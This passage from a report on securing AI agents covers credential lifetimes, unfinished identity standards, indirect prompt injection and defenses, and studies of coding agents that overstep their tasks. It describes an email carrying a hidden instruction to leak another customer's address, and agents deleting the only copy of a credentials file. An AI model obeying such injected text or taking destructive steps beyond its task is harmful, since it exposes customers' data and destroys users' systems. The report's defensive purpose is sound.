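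Simpler policies, such as lists of forbidden commands, often fail. Another paper in the survey tested 1,709 of these lists from GitHub and found gaps in 69 to 98.6 percent of them, depending on the kind of bypass. Listing what an agent may do is safer, because a forgotten entry blocks some work instead of allowing an attack.

### Unfinished standards

In April, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026, *AI Identity*) reviewed the existing standards for agents' credentials and found none that covered the whole process, so companies that want to follow an agreed standard will have to wait. Standards for identifying a program were the most mature, and those for passing permissions along a chain of agents were the least mature.

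NIST, the US standards institute, is still gathering opinions on how to identify and authorize AI agents. In February its cybersecurity center published a concept paper, NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The center asked how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with the task. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. It has since released a summary of them, but the project page still lists the status as "Soliciting Comments".

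NIST has made more progress on tokens in general, and in September it issued final guidelines on protecting them from misuse. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that the guidelines cover issuing, checking and revoking tokens. Much of this guidance should apply to agents too, since a stolen token works the same way whether it was issued to a person or an agent.

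The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, had four drafts on agent identity in early 2026. Prakash found that none of them fully handled chains of agents. One ties an agent's credential to its owner's, but works only between two parties. Another is meant to combine existing standards, but its authorization section read "TODO Security". All four drafts are only proposals, and companies may never adopt any of them.

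The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data, now includes OAuth, which lets a tool check the agent that contacts it but not the agents that passed on the job earlier. Prakash cites a 2025 scan in which the security company Knostic found that all of the roughly 2,000 MCP servers it checked lacked authentication. Many of them may have added it since.

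### What a one-hour token limits

Suppose a thief copies a key that lasts 90 days. The owner discovers the theft after 48 hours and revokes the key four hours later, so the thief has had 52 hours to use it. A one-hour token would have given him an hour at most, even if the owner never noticed.

This advantage disappears if the thief controls the program that renews the token. When the token expires, the program requests another, and the issuer provides it because the request comes from the right program on the right machine. SPIFFE's checks don't prevent this, since the program is genuine. Otsuka and colleagues likewise note that such certificates don't guarantee what a trusted program will do next.

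Over 52 hours, the thief gets 52 tokens. Revoking the current token barely slows him, because he can request another. The owner has to stop the issuer from renewing, and even then the last token may work for up to an hour at any service that checks tokens without contacting the issuer.

| What the thief has | 90-day key | One-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the credential | 52 hours | 1 hour at most |
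| Control of the program that uses it | 52 hours, or longer if the program gets a new key | Up to 53 hours |

Issuers can reduce this risk by tying renewal to the task. If a job should take two hours, the issuer can refuse to renew the token after that unless a person approves. One system in Rashidi's survey withdraws each permission as soon as the agent finishes the part of the job that needed it. These limits are less useful for a program that has to keep running indefinitely, such as the bookkeeping program that fetches invoices every night.

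A short lifetime also does little to prevent quick damage. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, far less than the lifetime of a one-hour token. An agent with a one-hour token that can delete a database is more dangerous than an agent with a 90-day key that can only change domains.

### 144 machine identities for every person

Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million corporate machine identities, which found 144 for every human identity. They also cite a survey in which only 21.9 percent of organizations gave agents their own identities. Another 45.6 percent had them use shared API keys, and the rest let them use employees' credentials.

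Figures like these often come from companies that sell software for managing machine identities, and alarming numbers help their sales. The ratio also depends on how an identity is defined, since a program with five keys could count as one identity or five. It covers all kinds of software, so it doesn't show how many AI agents there are.

At 144 machine identities per employee, a company with 1,000 employees has 144,000 of them. Checking each one by hand for five minutes a year would take 12,000 hours, or about seven people working full time. Even a much lower ratio would leave too many to check this way. Credentials that expire by default make the work more manageable, because the company has to check only those that somebody still wants.

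Shared keys also make revocation harder. If ten agents use the same key, the records may not show which of them deleted a file, and revoking the key stops all ten. The owner has the same reason to delay revoking the key as the developers who left leaked keys active for years.

### When every permission is correct

Narrow permissions limited what agents could do on parts of Hugging Face's systems, but an agent can also cause harm without exceeding its permissions, for example by obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or document it reads. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this attack, called indirect prompt injection, in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*.

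Suppose an agent has permission to read customers' emails, look up their addresses and send replies. One email contains an instruction to include the previous customer's address in the reply. If the agent follows it, every credential check succeeds, because the agent has permission for each step.

One defense is to label information with its source and restrict where it may go. A label could keep one customer's address out of another customer's email. Zhou and Zhang also distinguish between information that may inform an agent's decision and information that may authorize it. For example, an agent may use facts from a document in a report but may not follow an instruction in the document to add a recipient. This works only if the labels are accurate and stay attached when an agent summarizes the text or passes it on.

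An agent may also choose a harmful step when nobody is trying to mislead it. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents harmless tasks in 500 scenarios, for a total of about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, but another was the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted the credentials file. They had permission to delete it, and the user had not said which files to keep.

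In one comparison, Claude Code never exceeded its task when the instructions stated what it was allowed to touch, but exceeded it in 17.1 percent of runs when they didn't. The reported significance level implies that this was 13 runs out of about 76, so the exact rate is uncertain. Qu and colleagues kept only scenarios in which a careless agent would do more damage than a cautious one, so the rate in everyday work is probably lower.

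The choice of product made more difference than the choice of model. OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 percent of runs, depending on the model. The three products that act more freely overstepped in 5.4 to 27.7 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1 percent of runs in one product and 27.7 percent in another.

Rashidi describes a study of 290 public reports of misuse, which found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions. People who approve dozens of requests an hour are unlikely to read them all. A product could instead ask for approval only before irreversible actions, such as the deletions at PocketOS and in the tidy-up test.

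### Treating a model as an insider

In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider, who might make a mistake or come under someone else's control. He said an authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026).

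Microsoft sells both AI models and access-control software, so it could profit from this advice. The advice is still a sensible starting point, because a company can restrict an agent's permissions, as it can an employee's, without knowing whether the agent is dishonest, careless or under somebody's influence.

Stopping an agent in time is harder than stopping an employee. Nobody could have intervened within nine seconds at PocketOS, and OpenAI's staff took hours to begin stopping its agents on July 19. A stop button is much more useful if the most damaging actions are slow. Railway's 48-hour delay gives a person time to notice and cancel a deletion.

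Agents that run on the same model are also more likely than employees to make the same mistake at the same time. This leaves the average number of failures unchanged but makes it much more likely that many agents fail at once, as with wind farms that share one password. The effect is weaker than with a shared password because a model can respond to the same text in different ways.

A company can restrict what each agent can do by giving it its own narrow token, but many agents can still go wrong at once. So the company also needs a limit on what all of them can do together, such as a maximum number of deletions or payments per hour. Some of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey track shared limits of this kind.
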